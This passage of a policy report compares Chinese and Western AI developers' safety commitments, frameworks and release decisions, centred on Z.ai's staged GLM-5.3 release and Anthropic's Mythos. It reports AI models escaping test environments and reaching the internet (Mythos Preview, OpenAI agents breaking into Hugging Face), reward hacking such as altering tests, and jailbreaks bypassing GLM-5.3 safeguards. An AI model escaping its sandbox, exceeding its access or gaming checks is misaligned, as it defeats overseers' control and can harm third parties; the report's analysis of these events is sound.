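All three Chinese signatories are among those eight, compared with five of the other seventeen. Three companies are a small sample, but if the eight failures were random, there would be only about a one in twenty chance that they included all three. MiniMax and 01.AI joined just days before the deadline, but so did Nvidia and Magic, which both have frameworks on METR's list.

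In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Z.ai still had no published framework. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which had never promised one in Seoul, had none either. DeepSeek has since published its risk policy.

Publishing a framework is also a modest achievement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. This retreat has brought Western commitments closer to the Chinese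 ones, since the willingness to stop was the main thing in the Seoul text that the Chinese text lacked.

Compliance with the Chinese pledge is harder to check because most of the promises concern companies' internal practices. CAICT began collecting accounts of these practices in March 2025 and published summaries of 43 common ones that July. Concordia AI considered the summaries fairly generic, with little about individual companies. CAICT also leads the pledge, so it is collecting evidence on its own project's success.

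Observers disagree about who is taking part. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments in 2025, while Concordia AI reported that five companies had joined the original seventeen, which include DeepSeek. Both could be right if the original signatories didn't have to sign the new text. Thirteen companies have also signed the alliance's separate commitments on AI agents, according to AI Safety in China.

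### Who speaks at the forums

The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe it as a coalition of universities, state-backed research centers and think tanks under the industry ministry, with Tsinghua University at its center. Commercial developers are not among its core institutions. The association does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Singer, Elmgren and Guest think that the association's experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risk, but that the government backs it mostly to take part in global discussions.

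Senior scientists from China and the West have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, ended with a statement warning that advanced AI systems may deceive people and escape control. It called for red lines on AI behavior that outsiders can verify. According to Concordia AI, the signatories included Yao, the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, and two of the best-known Western researchers to warn about AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, also signed, one of the few times a leader of a Chinese AI company has publicly endorsed a warning about loss of control.

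The World AI Conference is much larger. In July 2026 it attracted 1,568 experts, 432 of them foreign speakers, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). It included several events on safety:

- Concordia AI ran a forum on frontier and agent safety, where the subjects included open weights and AI that improves itself. It named Bengio, Xue, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson and the United Nations official Amandeep Singh Gill as its main speakers.
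- The association held a closed-door dialogue on frontier safety and critical infrastructure, which Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes.
- More than 300 people from governments, UN agencies, universities, companies and civil society came to a governance forum, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

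Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone that many experts at the forums feared misuse was developing faster than society's defenses.

Company staff were better represented in Singapore, where the government brought researchers together in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) sets out the results and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, ways for people to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and methods for removing dangerous knowledge from open weights so that nobody can easily train it back in. People from Alibaba, ByteDance, Anthropic and OpenAI all put their names to this list of detailed technical problems, though they did so in their individual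 capacities.

The World Internet Conference's report from November 2025 is more official. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, but the writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference itself. The contributors included state media, telecommunications companies and CAICT. They recommended a global system centered on the United Nations and criticized export controls as a product of zero-sum thinking. AI Safety in China notes that the conference has close ties to the CAC, so its experts may influence the regulator. Official summaries of the conference's main sessions did not address AI safety.

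| Forum or document | Led by | From Chinese companies | From Western developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai statement, July 2025 | Academics | StepFun's co-founder | An adviser to xAI |
| World Internet Conference report, November 2025 | Conference body and academics | Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and others | No leading American laboratory |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Singapore's government and researchers | Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group, Huawei | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
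| Concordia AI's forum, July 2026 | Concordia AI | None among the main speakers | None among the main speakers |

Most Chinese statements on AI safety come from academics and state-backed institutions. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai do not appear on the contributor list of either the Singapore document or the World Internet Conference document.

### Why attendance is weak evidence

Going to a conference takes only a plane ticket and a few days of someone's time, so it isn't a costly signal, which is an act that a party would be unlikely to take unless it held certain beliefs. To use invented figures, suppose that nine in ten companies that worry about frontier risk would send someone to a safety forum, and that eight in ten companies that don't worry would do the same. Seeing a company there would then raise the odds that it worries by only an eighth. Any forum that is cheap and pleasant to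 attend has this problem.

Attendance also raises a participant's standing. Logogram calls it plausible that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety largely to be seen as among the world's farsighted technologists, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. A company similarly gains standing when its logo appears beside Anthropic's. The state gains too, and the experts in DigiChina's forum saw the 2026 conference in Shanghai as a venue for Beijing to promote its own model of global AI development.

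People who organize events on catastrophic risk also tend to invite people who take it seriously. Companies then choose whom to send, often a policy specialist or a safety researcher. That person may be sincere and knowledgeable but have little influence over what the company releases. This may be why Graylin and colleagues, who attended the same 2026 conference, found the labs paying so little attention to loss of control.

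Agreement is easier still when nobody has to give anything up. The Singapore Consensus argues that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of the work serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". That is a good reason to cooperate, but it also means that a contributor's name is little evidence of what their employer would give up.

The same caution applies to Western executives. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing AI development. No company offered to go first, and the Future of Life Institute points out that all three made their support conditional on other major developers, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

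### What Chinese scientists tell Chinese audiences

Chinese experts' statements about catastrophic risk are better evidence of their views when made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, because statements in English or at international meetings could be for show. Logogram studied three senior scientists, mostly through talks and articles in Chinese. Many of the talks had entirely Chinese audiences and nobody promoted them abroad, so they would have been a poor way to mislead foreigners.

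Huang Tiejun of Peking University chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote that machines could surpass the human brain, and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper that traced the dangers of artificial general intelligence to models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" nobody can control. Logogram finds parts of the paper confused but considers its list of causes close to earlier Western lists. In 2023 Huang signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He has since said it is better to speed up defenses than to slow development, comparing this to building a stronger shield instead of blunting the spear.

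Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Lab, argues that safety should improve at the same pace as capability. He calls this the "45-degree law", after the line it would make on a graph. Zhou began speaking publicly about safety more recently than Huang did, but has put more resources behind it. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, while Huang's academy, in Logogram's judgment, has not been a major producer of safety research.

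Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University helped found the field of AI in China. In 2022 he told an audience in Wuzhen that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots became as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about the difficulty of making neural networks reliable, which is closer to the broad Chinese sense of 失控 (loss of control) than to the idea of a model escaping its operators. He has also warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, which matches the usual Western sense. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasize danger.

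CAICT is a less reassuring case because, although its messages to foreign and Chinese audiences don't contradict each other, it gave more weight to catastrophic risks when foreigners were listening. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse at the 2025 conference in Shanghai, where Hinton and Bengio also spoke, but the Chinese-language risk ranking that CAICT published that November left those dangers out. In the preface to its report for Chinese industry, CAICT presents safety mainly as a condition of growth, writing that industry needs a "safety core" (安全内核) inside its "development flywheel" (发展飞轮).

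The statements foreign readers see most often are also less useful for this test. MIRI's collection of promising signals from China includes Zeng Yi telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and quotes from Zeng and Xue at a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders. These remarks may be sincere, but they were made in international settings.

Politics poses a different problem for statements made in Chinese. Logogram notes that prudent people in China avoid contradicting the Party, and that prominent people sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. They can speak more freely on subjects where the leadership has not yet settled on a position, so the date of a statement matters. Huang had no official line on loss of control to follow when he wrote about AI's dangers in 2015 and 2021. Since Xi warned about loss of control in July 2026, a Chinese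 scientist who does the same may simply be agreeing with him.

China's leaders may have heard at least one such warning early. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, told that July's conference that AI in charge of its own training could develop in ways humans can't predict or control. It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

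### What company leaders say

None of these scientists runs one of the Chinese companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. The chief executives of Chinese companies have said little about catastrophic risk in either Chinese or English, so there is hardly anything to compare between their statements at home and abroad. Readers can compare Amodei's essays with Anthropic's conduct, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has written no such essays.

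The Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek of "complete passivity" for leaving the question of existential risk to the government. The judgment is harsh, but it fits what Western attendees heard in Shanghai about safety as a compliance obligation. It may be a little unfair to any executive who sincerely believes the state should decide how much risk is acceptable.

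The clearest Chinese-language statements from inside a leading company are DeepSeek's December 2026 policy and Liu Shengyu's personal essay. Liu wrote for Chinese readers and had little to gain abroad, so the essay easily passes the language test. However, it is more about the power of a few companies than about the frontier risks in the policy.

### Western warnings in the Chinese technology press

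Chinese developers also read about AI safety and have easy access to Western warnings. For AI Frontiers, Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 pieces from mainland Chinese media about four Western essays: Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*; *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors; *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues; and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. All four predict AI far beyond human ability within a few years.

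The last two each received more than twenty Chinese articles and probably more than a million readers. Duff describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, but 85% of the pieces took no position on the essay. The coverage therefore shows that editors thought the subject worth reporting, not that they agreed with the essay. It also shows that a Chinese engineer who follows the technology press has very probably read about AI escaping human control.

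But Chinese readers often get an edited version. Only 43% of the pieces mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. One financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of these cuts without instructions from the state.

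The cuts remove passages on which the two sides disagree most. Readers of these translations learn that Amodei fears AI that nobody can control, but some don't learn that he also fears the Chinese government's use of AI. Those readers could conclude that Western and Chinese ideas of AI safety are more alike than they are.

### Doubters on both sides

Some prominent people in both countries think fears about the most advanced AI are exaggerated. In the United States, Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that AI is not about to threaten humanity's survival. In China, Zhang Bo dismissed the danger of people using AI to make weapons and regarded deepfake fraud as a more serious problem, although he was also warning about control in the same period. He took this position in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and may have changed his mind.

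A signature is weak evidence that a developer takes frontier risk seriously. Mistral, a European company, was one of the original signatories in Seoul, but according to the Future of Life Institute, its leaders consistently play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it.

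## What do developers do when a model looks dangerous?

The large Western laboratories have mostly tried to settle this in advance by publishing frontier safety frameworks. A framework is a company's plan for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities and for acting on the results. Most have four parts:

- Threat: the company describes how a model could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone with little training break into the computers that run a power grid.
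- Test: staff give the model tasks that resemble parts of the threat, in a closed environment and often with its filters off, to find out the most it can do.
- Threshold: the company decides which results would be serious enough to act on.
- Response: if a model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, restricts access or stops.

A developer has to decide what level of capability would be too dangerous before it tests the model. A company that sets this threshold after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching, will be tempted to decide that whatever its model can do is acceptable.

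### An American framework and a Chinese one

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting the flaws that matter in practice. A "Critical" model would open up new routes to severe harm.

The closest Chinese text is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets red lines, which mark unacceptable risks, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching a red line. A developer whose model stays below the yellow line can deploy it normally and keep monitoring it.

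| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself; others, such as self-replication, under study | The same three, plus manipulation, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems |
| At the lower threshold | Safeguards before release | Stronger safeguards and controlled release |
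| At the upper threshold | Safeguards during development as well | Suspend development, deployment or both |
| Who has to follow it | OpenAI | Nobody; it is guidance for developers |

The two texts have similar structures and cover mostly the same dangers. The clearest difference is over manipulation, and it does not divide Western developers from Chinese ones. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main list in the April 2025 revision, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. DeepSeek also included manipulation in its policy.

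A bigger difference is that OpenAI wrote rules for itself, while Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote advice for the industry. Their framework shows that Chinese specialists think about dangerous models much as OpenAI's specialists do, but it doesn't bind Alibaba or Moonshot.

OpenAI's commitment also has an exception that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so one company's release can lower the standard at another. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed and say publicly that it is relaxing them.

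### Who has a framework, and how outsiders grade them

The five leading Western developers all have frameworks. Among the large Chinese developers, DeepSeek now has a comparable document, its risk policy of December 2026. The policy is so new that DeepSeek has not yet had to apply it publicly to a major release.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is one of two outside projects that have compared companies more broadly. It covers risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, independent experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other two American companies, Meta and xAI, got a D, as did the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek. Alibaba Cloud, also Chinese, got a D-. These grades predate most of the conduct described below.

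Companies score higher on the index when they publish more information, which puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage. The institute has acknowledged that self-governance and public disclosure are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies depend less on self-governance because the state already regulates them.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, has a similar limitation. They looked for public safety documents on 30 AI agents, five of them from Chinese companies, and found a safety framework for only one of the five. They caution that the other companies may follow safety practices without documenting them publicly. Missing documentation was also common outside China, since 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests.

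Scorecards like these can show what a company has written down, but how it handles a model it considers dangerous is better evidence of what it does. The clearest Chinese example so far came from Z.ai in August 2026.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai had released an earlier model, GLM-5.2, with open weights on June 16. The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, examined it the following month. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai had published no results on the model's cyber abilities or its safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it was released, at about the level of a model Anthropic had launched in February.

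CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them. But it never refused in ten longer exercises that had it develop attack code as an agent without stating a malicious purpose. The safeguards apparently responded more to the wording of a request than to what the model was helping to do.

On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could evaluate the model first. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reprinted Wired article, quotes the company's post explaining the decision. Z.ai wrote that the new abilities could help defenders find and fix weaknesses sooner, but "they also create clear dual-use risks".

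Z.ai published its own cyber test results in the model card, *GLM-5.3*:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Attack tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the American models at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them. However, its biggest improvement over GLM-5.2 was in exploitation, the more dangerous skill. An outside test later supported the concern. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular had never recorded a stronger performance from an openly available model.

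GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of this improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. A company that checked for dangerous abilities only when it trained a new base model would have missed the change.

Z.ai wrote in the card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports, however, that the company had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai intended the model to get good at finding flaws, but its skill at exploiting them exceeded the company's goals.

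### What Z.ai did in the two weeks

Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai said it had added three kinds of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to make the model reject malicious tasks. Z.ai said it had designed them to allow legitimate work, such as fixing bugs and authorized security testing.

Accounts differ on who could use the model in the meantime. Wired describes a limited release to trusted partners, while DeepLearning.AI lists GLM-5.3 as available through Z.ai's coding subscription, from $18 a month, and its paid online interface. Both could be true, because eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says Z.ai reserved the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. Ordinary customers could probably use the model for coding while Z.ai withheld those features and the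 weights.

Z.ai also tried to use the model's skills for defense. On the day of the announcement, it opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, eWeek reports. It also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code for bugs.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, two weeks after the announcement. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German technology site, describes an unusual clause in the license. A company with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before it sells access to the model. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Everyone else can use, modify and resell GLM-5.3 much as they could GLM-5.2.

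Because the clause applies only to companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, it mainly affects the largest cloud companies and does little about criminals. It may have a commercial purpose. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Moonshot and Alibaba have both sought a share of the revenue that outside hosts earn from their models, and a right to approve the biggest hosts would give Z.ai some bargaining power.

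The release also removed much of the protection that Z.ai had just added. Of the three protections, only the trained refusals come with the download, and users can remove those too. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model, Axios reports.

A month later, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and found that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulations (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when customers distrust open weights, so its wording deserves some caution. But CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card contains no safety results that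 would contradict Anthropic's figures.

Z.ai therefore carried out parts of a frontier safety framework without having published one. It named a threat, tested the model and responded. It published no threshold, though one might have prevented a weakness in the response. Z.ai announced the length of the delay before its partners had finished testing, and kept to it. A company acting on test results would say that it will release the weights once the model meets some standard. KIberblick says outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved, and finds it more newsworthy that a company known for quick releases delayed one at all.

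Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously said publicly that it was delaying open weights for safety reasons.

### Anthropic and Mythos

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April, with Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues describe the model as the first that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI*, Anthropic disclosed that the model had escaped its test environment, connected to the internet and posted details of what it had done.

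Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to a few dozen organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, through a program called Project Glasswing. They used the model to look for flaws in important software and found more than 10,000. Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

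The general public got a version two months later. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on June 9 Anthropic launched the same underlying model under two names. The public version, Fable 5, had guardrails that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model. The other, Mythos 5, lacked some of those safeguards.

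CAISI's ExploitBench results allow a rough comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's test and 24.4% in Z.ai's own. Z.ai's way of running the test therefore seems to give slightly higher scores, so its 54.4% for GLM-5.3 would put that model a little below Mythos Preview. Within about four and a half months, anyone with the right hardware could download a model nearly as capable of developing attacks as the one Anthropic had kept from the public.

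Anthropic and Z.ai treated the same ability as dangerous. Both gave security partners early access, published counts of the flaws they had found and presented the release as a way to help defenders. They differed in how long they waited and in whether they kept control afterward. Anthropic can still tighten its guardrails or cut off a customer, while Z.ai gave up those options on August 28.

### Can an open release be a safety measure?

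Z.ai presented openness as a means of defense, not as a risk it had reluctantly accepted. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X, arguing that the world also needed "an open shield." Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai framed the launch as a challenge to Mythos's restricted approach, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have good defensive tools without depending on a few closed companies.

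One incident that summer gave this argument some support. OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. When Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, according to Axios, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Guardrails that can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker can hinder safety work as well as inconvenience users.

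The argument against openness is that an attacker gets the same tool and nobody can take it back. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* makes this point about GLM-5.2. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page and wrote that open-weight models with top cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells closed models.

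KIberblick argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines implied. Even the most heavily compressed copy of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes, so running it requires expensive equipment, and an attacker who can afford that could already pay for online access to a good model. But a company that offers a model online can notice an attacker and block the account, and no company can do this to someone running GLM-5.3 on private machines. This difference matters most for the well-funded attackers who could do the most damage.

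Developers have options between the two extremes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers and opening a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be controlled. Z.ai's staged release initially resembled this approach, but it moved from the first tier to the last on a fixed date and without published evidence.

Developers don't always close a model out of caution, either. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through its own online service. Webster attributes this mainly to business reasons, because Alibaba is a large cloud company that wants customers on its servers. A few months later, with Qwen 3.8, it went back to releasing the weights of its top models. If the closed release had been a safety measure, this reversal would imply that Alibaba had stopped worrying within months.

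### Moonshot, ByteDance and DeepSeek

Three other Chinese developers also took steps in 2026 that might count as safety work. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and a joint analysis by the American and British governments found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, Webster reports. By late October, Moonshot had limited such uses of Kimi, according to Concordia AI. The timing suggests that outside criticism may have had some effect, though Moonshot could already have been planning the limits. Any limits Moonshot applies on its own servers, like Z.ai's filters, would not affect people who had already downloaded the model.

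TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a new unit at the same level as ByteDance's main AI research team, led by a former TikTok executive who had overseen platform responsibility and livestreaming. The department reportedly grew out of a data team that dates from 2023. Its listed tasks are finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards and checking quality. That work can affect safety, but none of it is specifically about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and the manager's background suggests an emphasis on content. So the department's name alone is weak evidence that ByteDance has become more worried about frontier risk.

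DeepSeek worked on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its trainers wanted. For example, a coding agent might alter the test meant to check its program. In October, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing this behavior in agents. Z.ai has worked on the same problem, according to DeepLearning.AI, and sometimes used a second AI system to grade the first one's work.

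Western safety researchers study reward hacking because a model that learns to cheat its trainers may become hard to control. But a company that had never thought about loss of control would also want to fix reward hacking, because customers don't want an agent that fakes its results. The work shows that Chinese engineers understand the mechanism behind one of the main alignment problems, but it is weaker evidence of why they want to solve it.

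### Why did Z.ai wait?

Z.ai's delay seems to have been voluntary, which makes it better evidence of what the company believes than obedience to the content rules is. But the delay cost the company little, because customers could apparently keep paying for the model while people who wanted the weights waited two weeks.

The simplest explanation is that people at Z.ai believed the model could do harm. They released GLM-5.2 without publishing any cyber results, but when the exploitation scores more than doubled with the later model, they published several results and delayed its release. But several other things happened between June and August that make this change in behavior harder to interpret.

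One of them was pressure from the state. In July, Chinese officials met domestic AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* lists Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies that the commerce ministry consulted. One subject was whether foreign users should be able to download weights. A company in those meetings had good reason to show that it could manage releases responsibly before the ministry decided whether to restrict them.

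The government is less likely to have ordered the delay. The ministry was discussing how to keep valuable technology from foreigners, and a two-week wait followed by a worldwide release would not serve that goal. Webster points out that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, so officials evidently considered earlier open releases an acceptable risk, and they allowed this one too.

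Z.ai's warning that its model was almost too good at hacking also served as an advertisement to investors. CAISI reports that the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, was worth about $65 billion by mid-July and planned a second listing in Shanghai. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, responded to the announcement by calling the increase in scores "somewhat astounding".

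The trusted partners, the head start for defenders and the published count of flaws all resemble Project Glasswing, so imitation probably played a part too. Z.ai may simply have learned that serious laboratories launch models with strong cyber skills this way. Still, it had to recognize that GLM-5.3 was the kind of model the practice was meant for.

These explanations are compatible. All except pure marketing require Z.ai to have understood why a model that can develop attacks is dangerous, and even the marketing depended on an audience that understood this. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that Z.ai shares the Western concept of cyber risk. It is much weaker evidence that Z.ai gives that risk as high a priority as Anthropic does, because Z.ai delayed only briefly and then gave up control of the model.

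### After October, a harder signal to read

On October 16 China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps. Technology already made public through open-source releases is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

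Concordia AI does not expect the controls to stop companies in China from releasing open-weight models. The controls fit a pattern that Cheung and Wang (2026) had described in August in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Under that pattern, companies would release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Cheung and Wang see support for open weights as partly a response to China's shortage of computing power, which gives Beijing its own reason to keep some models open.

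The draft makes later conduct harder to interpret. If a Chinese company now holds back its weights, it may be worried about the model or waiting for a license. Z.ai's delay in August came before the draft, although it followed the ministry's consultations. Moonshot's limits on Kimi, which Concordia AI reported two weeks after the draft appeared, are more ambiguous.

American conduct became harder to interpret in the same way, and earlier. RANE reports that on June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using them. Later that month, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the Trump administration was still debating how best to release the two models. Any restriction on them after June 12 may therefore reflect the government's wishes as much as Anthropic's.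 The April decision about Mythos Preview is clearer evidence of Anthropic's own judgment, because it came before the controls.

### The same test for Western companies

Anthropic, too, had reasons to restrict Mythos Preview in April besides believing it was dangerous. The restriction brought the company enormous attention and strengthened its reputation for caution, which helps it sell to businesses. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the Glasswing group an "elite and limited commercial consortium" and notes that it left out OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. A large model is also expensive to run, so a company short of computing power might prefer to start with a few dozen customers.

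Anthropic chose to keep its best model off general sale for about two months, and the public version had weaker cyber abilities than customers would have liked. Its later delay in training its next model probably hurts its business more, because rivals can use the time to catch up.

| Step | Known legal requirement | Cost to the company | Likely motives besides belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | None | Two months without general sales | Publicity, reputation, limited computing power |
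| Z.ai delays GLM-5.3's weights, August | None, but the ministry was consulting companies | Two weeks | Publicity, investors, avoiding stricter rules, imitation |
| ByteDance forms a data and safety department, August | None | Staff and management time | Better training data, content compliance |
| DeepSeek reduces reward hacking, by October | None | Research time | Better products |
| Moonshot limits cyber uses of Kimi, by October | None, but draft export controls were out | Some lost or annoyed users | Foreign criticism, customers, regulators |
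| Anthropic delays training, November | None | Two months of progress on its next model | Reputation, influence on regulation |

OpenAI is closer to Anthropic than to Z.ai on this test. It gives its most advanced models to a limited number of partners before a full release, and it requires organizations to register to use the models best at developing attacks. It also had a strong reason to look careful after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

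Business models explain part of the difference between the two countries' companies. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by keeping their models on their own servers, so restricting access fits how they already work. Chinese start-ups have fewer chips for serving customers, and Webster argues that open releases bring them the attention they need to attract investors and staff. Keeping GLM-5.3 closed permanently would have been a bigger departure from Z.ai's usual strategy than restricting Mythos was from Anthropic's.

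Several Chinese experts also told Webster that American laboratories were about six months ahead and so would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. A Chinese company that believes this can take the danger seriously and still release its weights, because it expects the Americans to warn it. GLM-5.3 was a test of this reasoning. Anthropic had warned in April about models with this kind of ability, and Z.ai responded by waiting two weeks.

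## What do safety tests of the models show?

To judge how dangerous a model is, testers have to measure both what it can do and what it refuses to do. In a capability test, the tester usually turns off the developer's filters, because a refusal would hide an ability. In a refusal test, the tester leaves the safeguards on and sends harmful requests, some of which include a jailbreak, a trick meant to make a model answer requests it normally refuses.

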